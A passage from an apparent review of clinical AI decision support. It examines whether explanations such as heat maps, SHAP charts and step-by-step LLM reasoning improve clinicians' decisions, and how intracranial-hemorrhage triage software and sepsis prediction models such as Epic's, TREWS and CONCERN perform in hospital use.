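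Other experiments also show that heat maps help only a little when the model is sound. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain MRI scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, though the second increase could be due to chance. Explanations that resemble a dermatologist's own reasoning may help somewhat more. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, they raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 2.8 points compared with the same kind of AI without them.

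Some favorable results come from experiments that could not test whether clinicians catch the AI's errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but all the advice was correct, as it was in the earlier experiment with arrows on chest X-rays.

### Liking an explanation and acting on it

When asked, clinicians usually say they want reasons. In a study by Diprose and colleagues (2020), 170 physicians completed a survey about a diagnostic problem that a hypothetical machine-learning risk calculator could resolve. They saw the calculator's output without an explanation and with two different kinds of explanation. Most (88%) preferred an output with an explanation, and those who felt they understood an output were more likely to trust it. But the two kinds of explanation did not differ in their influence on what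 the physicians said they would do. A survey like this measures how convincing physicians find an explanation, and they could find one equally convincing when the answer is wrong.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, compared clinicians' opinions with their decisions. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to treat four patients with sepsis on a screen while thinking aloud. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to change the intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They treated the first patient without AI. For the second they saw only the AI's recommendation, for the third the recommendation and a SHAP chart of the five most influential variables, and for the fourth a chart of alternative treatments.

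Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it showed a SHAP chart than when it gave only a recommendation, and the chart also increased their confidence in their own choice more. But they picked the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen its recommendation. Each display was used for 24 decisions, so that is a difference of two decisions. The researchers deliberately picked cases in which the AI departed from common practice, so low agreement is unsurprising, and nobody knows which treatments were right.

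The recordings show that clinicians responded to the AI in four ways, which the percentages don't distinguish. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout. Twelve negotiated with it, for example by accepting the fluids but postponing the vasopressor. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation in full, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation.

At least one clinician used the SHAP chart to reject the AI's advice. The chart listed a low blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measurement, and the clinician couldn't see why that would favor fluids over vasopressors. But the chart didn't show why the AI had chosen the treatment, so the clinician hadn't checked the AI's reason for it. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and picks a treatment for each group. The researchers trained a second model to predict a patient's group, and the chart explained that second model. The kidney value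 helped explain why the patient was in the group, but the clinician reasonably took it as a reason for giving fluids.

Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of method can change what such a chart seems to show. They compared several combinations and found that theirs gave simpler and more "clinically sensible" explanations. Designers have good reason to prefer a chart that makes sense to doctors, but choosing charts this way can hide cases where the model doesn't make sense.

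Eleven of the clinicians wanted to examine the patient instead. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluids, the next step would be to raise the patient's legs and do an ultrasound scan, which help show whether more fluid would improve the circulation. Examining the patient in this way can verify the AI's conclusion, and would work just as well if the AI gave no reasons for it.

### Whether a bare alert is safer

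These experiments support a reasonable case for withholding reasons. A bare alert gives the clinician no explanation to believe, so the only way to judge it is to look at the patient or the scan. Written reasons made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice, and the primary care physicians gained most from a bare prediction. Even an accurate heat map didn't expose a model that was relying on bones.

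Written explanations are more likely to do net harm when alerts are often wrong. Compared with a bare prediction, the written explanation raised lay people's scores by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered them by 6.5 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the explanation does more good than harm only if the AI is right more than 58% of the time. The AI in that experiment was right 83% of the time, but ContaCT's stroke alerts could be right less than 58% of the time, and the Houston sepsis alerts were right far less often than that. The break-even point would be different for clinicians, but explanations that persuade would still do more harm the less often the alerts were right.

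However, a bare output can mislead people too. Lay people lost 14.6 points when a bare prediction was wrong, and Jabbour's biased model misled clinicians even when they saw no heat map. Withholding reasons can also lead clinicians to reject correct advice, which was the more damaging error in the brain-scan experiment with and without location marks. The best argument against bare alerts is therefore that good reasons would help clinicians accept correct outputs without making them accept more wrong ones.

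An experiment published in 2026 supports that reply. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each, from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Some had no AI, and the others got GPT-4's diagnosis as a short answer, as a list of five possibilities with reasons, or with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got the short answer (p = 0.04).

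Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists to spot GPT-4's mistakes. Their own figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 don't support this when the comparison is with the short answer:

| GPT-4's output | Short answer | Five possibilities (first one) | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
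| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses equally often with the short answer and with the step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning seems mainly to have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses, even when the reasoning was faulty. If they had checked it carefully, faulty reasoning should have deterred at least some of them. The list of five possibilities was much worse, since radiologists followed its first diagnosis 80% of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete and discourage people from considering other diagnoses.

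Part of the 7.2-point advantage also comes from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a short answer. Among cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. It still had a significant advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors (p = 0.016), so it remains unclear whether the reasoning itself helped. The short answers averaged 63 words and sometimes mentioned findings, so they contained more than a bare alert would, which probably made the difference between the formats smaller.

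Step-by-step reasons may help specialists reject good advice less often without accepting bad advice more often. This would be a benefit even if the radiologists were not verifying anything, but it depends on the reader's skill and on advice that is usually right, and a nurse with a sepsis alert may have neither. Reasons could also help people other than the alert's recipient. A clinician with one patient may not notice that a heat map highlights the bones, but a hospital team that reviewed several hundred maps from Jabbour's biased model would probably see the pattern and could switch the model off.

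## Imaging alerts in hospital use

Researchers choose what appears on the screen in an experiment, but in a hospital the display depends on the product, its version and the country. A radiologist who gets an alert may see a flag alone, a few selected images or an outline of the suspected finding. Most studies of daily use concern software that checks head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull.

### The cost of a false flag

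The largest study of reading time comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose teleradiology program employs radiologists to read scans remotely. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) covers 61,704 head scans from the 14 months after the program adopted CINA ICH, software from the French company Avicenna.ai. Only 2.7% of the scans showed a bleed, and the software's PPV was 21.1%, so almost four in five flags were false. The table shows how long radiologists spent reading scans in which they found no bleed.

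| Scans without a bleed | Number | Mean reading time | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 49,007 | 8 min 25 s | 6 min 48 s |
| With the software, not flagged | 52,281 | 8 min 38 s | 6 min 53 s |
| With the software, falsely flagged | 4,464 | 9 min 40 s | 8 min 7 s |

*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025) reports an increase of 1 minute 14 seconds for false flags, which is the difference between the last two medians.

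*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026) describes a system that gave the VA radiologists overlays to view while reading scans, as well as alerts. Some of them wanted more precise localization, so the overlays probably weren't very exact. False flags seem to take up radiologists' time even when they have some indication of what triggered the software.

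The flags may not have caused the whole delay. The study's data card, *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), links the false flags to image artifacts, calcium deposits, strokes and changes after surgery. A scan with any of these would probably take longer to read even without a flag. Comparing all the scans without a bleed before and after the change avoids this problem. Their mean reading time rose by about 18 seconds, from 8:25 to 8:43. False flags account for only about five seconds of that increase. The other 13 come from scans that the software did not flag, perhaps because radiologists spent time looking at its output or because something else about the program had changed.

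For a single scan, the VA figures support the FDA's assumption that a false ContaCT alert takes little time, since the mean difference was about a minute. But the software produced 3.7 false flags for every correct one. If the false flags caused the delay, they added about four minutes of reading for each correctly flagged bleed, and 77 hours in total. The radiologists were also already going to read these scans, whereas a ContaCT alert interrupts a specialist who was doing something else, and that interruption probably takes up more than a minute.

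The effect on other patients' waits looks small. In the earlier queueing example, false alarms that took 50% longer to read added about 22 minutes to the average wait for an unflagged scan. The VA radiologists took only 12% longer to read falsely flagged scans, which would add about four minutes.

Radiologists also take longer when they are shown more. In *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020) studied ten radiologists who read 1,832 mammograms with an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots. The researchers measured reading time as the interval between one signed report and the next on weekends, when there are few interruptions. Each mark added 4.35% to the reading time, after adjustment for the number of images, breast density and the radiologist's assessment. The researchers had expected radiologists to disregard the marks when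 there were many of them.

For a mammogram that takes two minutes without marks, the first mark adds about five seconds. That is cheap, and it fits the theory that a marked spot is quick to check. But the average mammogram had 2.8 marks, which would add about 13%, much the same as the delay for a falsely flagged head scan. (Mammograms that attract many marks may also be harder to read, and Schwartz and colleagues could not confirm that the radiologists spent the extra time on the marks.)

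### RAPID ICH in a Danish hospital

How often radiologists must check false alerts depends on the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. The PPV can be far lower in a hospital than in the developer's test. Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, tested RAPID ICH on 844 consecutive head scans from an emergency department in Denmark. The software returns the slices that may show bleeding, labeled "suspected hemorrhage", so the radiologist knows which ones to check.

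Two senior neuroradiologists found bleeding in 63 of the scans. RAPID ICH flagged 55 of these and 203 others, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 21.3%. A first-year resident who read the same scans without the software had a PPV of 45.5% and missed three bleeds, while the software missed eight.

The FDA clearance for this version listed a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 94.3%. Based on those figures and the share of Danish scans that showed a bleed, a hospital would have expected a PPV of about 56%. The actual specificity was 74%. The scans date from 2021, and the current product may do much better, since the clearance for a later version, 3.0, lists a specificity of 100%. A hospital would still be wise to test it on its own patients.

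Many of the false flags had ordinary causes. The software flagged thickening of the brain's outer membrane as blood on 71 scans, and calcium in the choroid plexus, the tissue that produces cerebrospinal fluid, on 58. A radiologist can often recognize these quickly after opening the right slice, so the false flags should be easier to dismiss when an alert includes labeled slices. Antulov and colleagues didn't test this, because their readers never saw the flags.

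A low PPV can also make accurate software seem inaccurate. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* describes a month's use of software that detects blocked brain arteries in one emergency department. The software found both blockages among 48 patients and had a specificity of 92%, but the radiologists thought it was inaccurate because four of its six alerts were false. They were right about the alerts, which were the part of its work they noticed, but six alerts are far too few to judge a product by.

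### Time to opening a scan

Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, measured how long 8,723 head scans at the University of Chicago waited before a radiologist opened them. The software came from Aidoc, whose model card describes the output as a "binary notification" of a suspected bleed. In Chicago, the software also let the radiologist view selected images of the finding in a small window.

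| Minutes before a radiologist opened the scan | Not flagged, mean (median) | Flagged, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients | 85 (16) | 72 (14) |
| Inpatients | 390 (298) | 352 (298) |
| Outpatients | 674 (326) | 70 (35) |

Flagged outpatient scans waited ten hours less on average than unflagged ones, but there were only 39 of them. The difference for emergency patients could be chance. The inpatient difference was statistically significant, but the median waits were identical, so the flag made no difference to the typical scan. Ginat compared flagged and unflagged scans from the same months, and moving flagged scans up the list delays the unflagged ones, which exaggerates the gain.

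Ginat also points out that the selected images help a radiologist judge whether a notification is true or false. A radiologist who sees an artifact or a very small bleed in them may decide to leave the scan until later, so a longer wait for a flagged scan could be a sign that the radiologist had checked the alert.

The AI system at a Swedish university hospital showed radiologists only a flag in the list of scans, making it one of the closest matches to an alert-only system. In *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System*, Bark, Basu and colleagues (2024) found a positive predictive value of 82.3% there but no significant time saving in any category. Outside office hours, the median time to a report on an urgent scan was 27.5 minutes with a flag and 28.4 without one. Seventeen flagged patients got their report at least half an hour sooner than was typical, but none of them needed surgery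 or more intensive care. Doctors at this hospital already marked which scans were urgent, so the software could do little to improve the reading order.

Alerts saved the most time on scans that nobody had considered urgent. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes software at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, that changed a scan's priority from "routine" to "stat" if it detected a bleed. The median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes for the upgraded scans and 512 minutes for those that stayed routine.

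Other results are mixed. Kim, Jang and Oh found that radiologists read scans with bleeding sooner after their hospital introduced such software, and were no less accurate. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a test on nearly 10,000 head scans in Alabama in which the software did not speed up reports on bleeds. For clots in the lungs, Thompson and colleagues cite one study that found a significant saving of 12 minutes and another in which a saving of seven minutes could have been due to chance. Flags seem to help most where a scan would otherwise wait for hours, and a flag without an explanation is enough for that.

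### When the radiologist disagrees with the flag

At Geisinger, radiologists found no bleed on 34 of the scans that the software had moved up, and they had no mark to show them where to look again. A neuroradiologist later reviewed those 34 scans and found four probable bleeds (12%) that the radiologists had missed. That rate is close to the 9% in the earlier example, where a clinician searched a flagged stroke scan and found nothing, but with so few scans the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 27%.

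Weissflog and colleagues describe a similar check with Aidoc's software. The software flagged 28 scans that radiologists had reported as clear, and three neuroradiologists agreed that 16 of them showed bleeding. The overlooked bleeds were mostly near the surface of the brain or along the fold between its two halves. A location mark might well have helped radiologists find these bleeds, since the reviewers could see the blood when they went back to the scans.

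Radiologists can also accept a flag that they should reject. Bark and colleagues looked for this among 49 false flags and found three in which the first report described a bleed that the final report ruled out. They doubted that the software had misled anyone, because a specialist judged that all three scans could plausibly have shown blood. But a flag is most likely to affect the decision when a scan is ambiguous, so the specialist's judgment doesn't rule out the software's influence. Still, three out of 49 is far below the rate at which the radiologists in Bernstein's study accepted false alarms. The Alabama results are less reassuring, since Diagnostic Imaging reports that radiologists there had higher specificity without the software.

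Breast screening provides the best evidence on how often doctors reject correct flags. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, two radiologists and an AI program from Lunit each read the mammograms of almost 55,000 women. The trial's protocol, *Image analysis with artificial intelligence to increase precision in breast cancer screening* (2022), describes the AI as an "independent reader". If any of the three flagged a mammogram, the case went to a consensus discussion on whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, sorts these decisions by which readers had flagged the mammogram.

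| Flagged by | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panels were about three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist alone as a woman flagged only by the AI, but they found more than twice as many cancers among the women flagged only by the AI. They also recalled most of the women flagged by both radiologists but not by the AI, and very few of those women had cancer.

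This looks like under-reliance, but the panels may instead have chosen well, dismissing the AI's false alarms and recalling only women with convincing flags. That would also explain the high cancer rate among the women they recalled. Telling the two apart requires knowing how many of the 1,800 women they didn't recall had cancer. If the panels had recalled women flagged only by the AI as often as those flagged by a lone radiologist, they would have recalled about 180 more. Six cancers among those 180 would have matched the cancer rate among women recalled after a lone radiologist's flag. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers plan to count the cancers found between screenings.

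The panels also had some reason to doubt the AI when it alone flagged a mammogram, because two radiologists had already found nothing suspicious in it. When a single radiologist flagged one, only one colleague had disagreed.

The software scores each mammogram, and AuntMinnie shows two that only the AI had flagged, with scores of 73 and 54. The first belonged to a 55-year-old woman whose cancer had already spread to a lymph node. How much of the AI's finding the panels saw matters, but Dembrower and colleagues break the results down by who raised the flag, not by what the panel saw. A panel that knew only that the AI had flagged a mammogram would have had to search for something two radiologists had missed, and a mark showing the location could have helped. If the panel had a mark and still saw nothing wrong, the mark was not enough. The researchers suggest that mammograms flagged only by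 the AI may contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, in which case the limit is human perception, as with the ECG model.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies gave one group of radiologists the flag alone and a similar group the same flag with its basis. Comparing hospitals doesn't replace such a test, because too much else differs between them.

| Study | What the radiologist saw | PPV | Main result |
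|---|---|---|---|
| Bark and colleagues | Flag in the list | 82.3% | No significant time saved |
| Ginat | Flag and selected images | 85.9% | Outpatient and inpatient scans opened sooner |
| VA teleradiology program | Overlay on the scan | 21.1% | About a minute longer for false flags |

The VA radiologists saw the most of the basis for their alerts and had the most trouble with false flags, but this is not good evidence against the overlay because their software was wrong far more often. Without the overlay, a false flag might have taken them two minutes or no extra time, and we cannot tell which from the records.

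The records also make it hard to tell whether radiologists follow flags too readily. In all three studies in the table, the radiologists' reports determined whether a flag counted as correct. If a radiologist wrongly accepted a false flag and nobody corrected the report, the study counted the flag as a success. Automation bias would therefore make the software look more accurate. Antulov and colleagues avoided this problem by having neuroradiologists judge the scans without seeing the flags.

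A hospital could run the missing comparison by showing the location on a random half of flagged scans and having independent readers judge all of them. The CADt rule is an obstacle for triage products in the United States, but the comparison may be easier to run in Europe. Ferrum Health, which distributes CINA ICH, notes that the function that outlines the bleed is available only in the EU. *CINA ICH*, a page by Incepto, another distributor, describes a version that draws a box around the bleed.

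### When no flag appears

Four years after authorizing ContaCT, the FDA had reason to doubt its assumption that a missed blockage does no harm. In a letter to health-care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), the FDA warned that information from real-world use suggested some providers might not know what the software was for. Triage software cannot rule out a blocked artery, and the FDA said that relying on it for diagnosis could lead to injury or death. The letter gives no number of cases, so it is evidence that the agency saw a risk, but not of how often providers make this mistake.

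The radiologist Vivek Bansal suggested in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning* that any over-reliance by stroke teams might come from trying to do the right thing for a patient under tight time constraints. Some products also send an explicit message when they detect nothing. The version of CINA ICH that Incepto describes sends a picture with the words "no findings suggestive of ICH identified", which is similar to the false "Normal" label that led radiologists in Bernstein's study to miss cancers.

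In the VA program, 99.3% of the scans that the software processed and didn't flag had no bleed, according to the radiologists' reports. As with the Houston sepsis alerts, this figure was high mostly because the condition was rare, since 97.3% of all processed scans had no bleed. The software missed 384 of the 1,576 bleeds, or about one in four. It also failed to process 5.5% of the scans.

In its letter, the FDA reminds providers that stroke software may not cover every artery in the brain, and advises them to check the labeling for the ones it covers. An artery the software doesn't examine may therefore be blocked without triggering an alert.

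## Sepsis and deterioration alerts in hospital use

A sepsis alert is often a forecast that nobody can confirm until the patient gets worse or recovers, whereas a radiologist can check a flag against a scan that already shows the bleeding or blockage. Hospitals use sepsis forecasts every day, and some systems show much more of the basis for their alerts than others. One could compare these systems to see whether showing more leads to better care.

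### Surveys after real alerts in Pennsylvania

Staff who got an alert from EWS 2.0, the University of Pennsylvania's sepsis model, saw recent laboratory results and vital signs but not what had raised the score. Five months after the alerts began, Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues surveyed nurses and providers (doctors and advanced practice clinicians) within six hours of each alert and again after 48 hours (*Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, 2019). The model produced 362 alerts in six weeks. Half of the nurses and 30% of the providers answered the first survey.

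| Answer within six hours of the alert | Nurses (180) | Providers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the patient had sepsis | 13% | 40% |
| Found something new after responding | 24% | 13% |
| Did not change their view of the patient's risk | 55% | 62% |
| Changed the patient's care | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Most providers learned nothing new from the alert. *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning System*, a conference abstract on part of the same survey, reports that those who found the alert unhelpful complained that irrelevant findings or abnormalities they already knew about had triggered it. Those who found it helpful mentioned better team communication and closer monitoring. Giannini and colleagues found that 27% of flagged patients already had orders for at least two of the usual sepsis steps (antibiotics, blood cultures and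 a lactate test). A doctor who has already ordered these gains little from an alert, however much information it shows.

Many of the other patients showed few signs of sepsis yet. Only 11% of flagged patients met the criteria for severe sepsis or septic shock when the alert fired, compared with 30% two days later. In the conference abstract, the share of providers who found the alert helpful rose from 13% at six hours to 33% at 48 hours, perhaps because some of the forecasts had come true by then. But only 30 providers answered the later survey.

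Giannini and colleagues measured what the alerts changed by running the model silently for about six months, recording which patients it would have flagged, and then sending alerts for about eight months. With the alerts, staff ordered slightly more lactate tests and gave more intravenous fluids, but they did not start antibiotics significantly sooner, and deaths did not change significantly. The effect was clearest for patients whom nobody had suspected of having sepsis. Among those who needed intensive care, the median time to transfer fell from 24 hours to 8. Imaging flags also saved the most time on scans that nobody had considered urgent. In both cases, an alert without an explanation may be enough to make someone look.

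The missing reasons were probably not the main cause of the poor ratings. Penn's previous sepsis alert used standard criteria based on temperature, pulse, breathing and white blood cells, which any doctor could look up. Chen, an intensive-care physician who summarized a survey about that alert, reports that clinicians were skeptical of it too and saw little benefit, even though it led them to act.

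### What an Epic score means

Epic's sepsis model is far more widely used than Penn's. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals had the second version of Epic's model by August 2025, while more than 100 health-care organizations still used the first.

The first version had a poor record. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2021 Michigan validation found a PPV of 12% and an AUROC of 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across outside tests, including the one by Kamran and colleagues. Wong and colleagues point out that the model used antibiotics as a predictor,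 which would help to explain why its scores followed doctors' suspicions. Showing the basis for the alert could have helped, because a doctor who saw "antibiotics" at the top of a list of reasons would have known that the alert added little.

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Each hospital system trains it on its own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The table shows its performance with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

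| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold score (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

With these thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. Dutta and colleagues, who tested the model at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, also note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Even at very high thresholds, fewer than half of the flagged patients there had sepsis. A nurse would therefore learn very little from seeing the score in an alert unless the hospital also explained how often patients with that score have sepsis.

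The second version is clearly better than the first, whose PPV was 7% to 14% in the same four systems at the same sensitivity. It also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC dropped little or not at all for scores from before cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate order. Some of the model's apparently early predictions may therefore still come after a doctor has started to worry.

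The second version of Epic's model is better than the first but harder to explain, because the first was a weighted sum and explaining the second requires an approximate method such as SHAP, which has the problems described earlier. Epic's customers can read how the company developed the model, but what clinicians see depends on the hospital. Saint Louis used a pop-up with a few choices, while Mass General Brigham kept the scores hidden during its test.

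Nurses would need to know that the model's early scores are unreliable until a complete blood count comes back, and that Epic recommends disregarding them. In Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count. A nurse who didn't know to disregard the early scores might take the absence of an alert as a good sign.

### Confirm, dismiss or pause

TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University, shows its users considerably more. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield et al., 2022) describes the version at a 285-bed community hospital. Each alert leads to a page that lists the measurements in the model with the patient's values and marks the most important ones with stars. To choose the stars, the software replaces each value in turn with the average across patients and records how much the predicted risk changes.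 For example, if a risk of 30% would fall to 18% with an average lactate but only to 27% with an average pulse, the lactate is more likely to get a star. If two kidney tests carry nearly the same information, replacing one of them may barely change the prediction, in which case neither gets a star.

The hospital asks the clinician to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until there is more information. Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, and for 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues say that most other systems either get a response to between 6% and 45% of alerts or need dedicated staff. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

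Interviews with 13 doctors and seven nurses suggest that this response came from trust in TREWS rather than from the list and the stars. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it checked each measurement against a fixed limit. They did not think that knowing its logic in a particular case would change their decision, and they had little time to study which features mattered. They trusted TREWS because they had watched it work on different patients, because colleagues recommended it, or because they knew how the developers had tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the doctor's own, which is the question a supporter of Holm's Validation View would ask.

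These clinicians did want to verify the conclusion, and they did it by examining the patient. An emergency doctor said that the system "can't help you with what it can't see". Early feedback of this kind led the developers to delay each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. The delay probably helped doctors verify alerts more than the stars did, because it gave them something to find at the bedside. But it also means the alert comes too late for doctors to treat the patient before an organ starts to fail.

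The interviews were with people at one hospital who had used TREWS for at least six months and agreed to talk about it, so clinicians who had given up on the system were less likely to be included. The list of values may also have helped the interviewees more than they realized, since it saved them from searching the chart.

The main evidence on patient outcomes is a study by Adams and colleagues of more than 590,000 hospital visits. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. That is a large difference, but *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* notes that this was a cohort study. Patients were not randomly assigned to a fast or slow response. Doctors may respond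 faster when the sepsis is obvious, and patients with obvious sepsis may be easier to treat. A crowded emergency department could also cause both slow responses and worse care. The bias could run the other way if the sickest patients got the fastest attention. All the clinicians used the same system, so the result is evidence about acting quickly but not about whether the stars helped.

### A score based on nurses' concern

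CONCERN predicts deterioration from any cause, using patterns in how nurses monitor patients and keep records. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often, at unusual times, and to write more comments in the record. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains that colleagues rarely look at these notes, although a nurse's concern is a valid reason to act before vital signs change. The model turns these patterns into hourly risk scores, which Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes as "easy-to-read".

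Even if the screen showed only the score, a doctor could check its basis unusually well by asking the nurse, who may be able to explain in a sentence what looked wrong. The score is less useful to that nurse because it partly reflects the nurse's own concern. A doctor who treated a high score and a worried nurse as two separate warnings would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

The 2025 trial assigned whole hospital units to use CONCERN or not. It covered 60,893 hospital stays on 74 units in two health systems, and CONCERN reduced the risk of death by 35.6%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*. This is an adjusted reduction in the risk at any given moment, so it does not mean that 35.6% fewer patients died. Becker's also reported that hospital stays were 11.2% shorter, but a 2026 correction lowered that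 figure to about 4%, as Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*.

More patients on the CONCERN units had unplanned transfers to intensive care. Combined with the lower risk of death, this suggests that staff were moving deteriorating patients sooner. The trial is the best evidence that any of these four systems helps patients, but it compared having CONCERN with not having it, so it cannot show whether displaying more or less information would have worked better.

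### Differences other than disclosure

TREWS shows clinicians more information than EWS 2.0 and was better received, but other differences between the two systems could explain the better reception. Epic's model differs from both in its combination of information shown and reception.

| | EWS 2.0 | Epic, version 2 | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts judged correct | 29% | 13% to 26% | 38% of those evaluated |
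| Who or what judged them | Criteria applied to records | Criteria applied to records | The clinicians who evaluated them |
| When the alert came | Median of about 5 hours before severe sepsis | Median of 2 to 10 hours before sepsis | After a sign of organ dysfunction |
| Response the hospital wanted | Bedside assessment | Set by each hospital | Confirm, dismiss or pause |

Training and rollout also differed. The TREWS team went to staff meetings, met users individually and added a button for questions about the system's behavior. It switched on the alerts in the emergency department first and refined the model there before extending it to the wards. Any of this could have made staff more willing to respond.

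An alert's accuracy can change without any change in what clinicians are told about its basis. When the four health systems in Wong's study replaced the first version of Epic's model with the second, they changed only the model, not the workflow. If nurses there now take the alerts more seriously, the higher positive predictive value is enough to explain it.

Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, accepts that no single cause explains why TREWS did better than Epic's model, but gives much of the credit to the clinicians who helped design it. Their involvement plausibly helped, and it may be why TREWS alerts come only after signs that a doctor can check. But its effect is hard to separate from those of better accuracy, later alerts and more training. Mirugwe also cites a figure from one health system, where staff acknowledged 13% of Epic alerts in 2023.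 This is not directly comparable with the 89% for TREWS, which counts recorded evaluations rather than acknowledged pop-ups.

Randomized trials don't settle the matter. Yin and colleagues found 28 such trials of hospital surveillance systems outside intensive care. Systems based on predictive models had an odds ratio for death of 1.22 compared with standard care (95% credible interval 0.61 to 2.31), which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. The estimate excludes CONCERN because its trial included intensive-care units. The review did not compare more interpretable systems with less interpretable ones as randomized alternatives. Some systems sent alerts to clinicians, while others showed information only on a screen that someone had to check, and only some had a prescribed response.

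Results from emergency departments are more encouraging. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies and finds a 19% lower risk of death with sepsis alerts. In a Thai trial described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems*, 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour when doctors had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. Both results compare care with an alert to care without one.

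To measure the effect of disclosure alone, a hospital would have to use the same model, threshold and workflow in all its units and show the starred list to a random half of them. None of the evaluations of these four systems did this.

### Judging an alert after treatment

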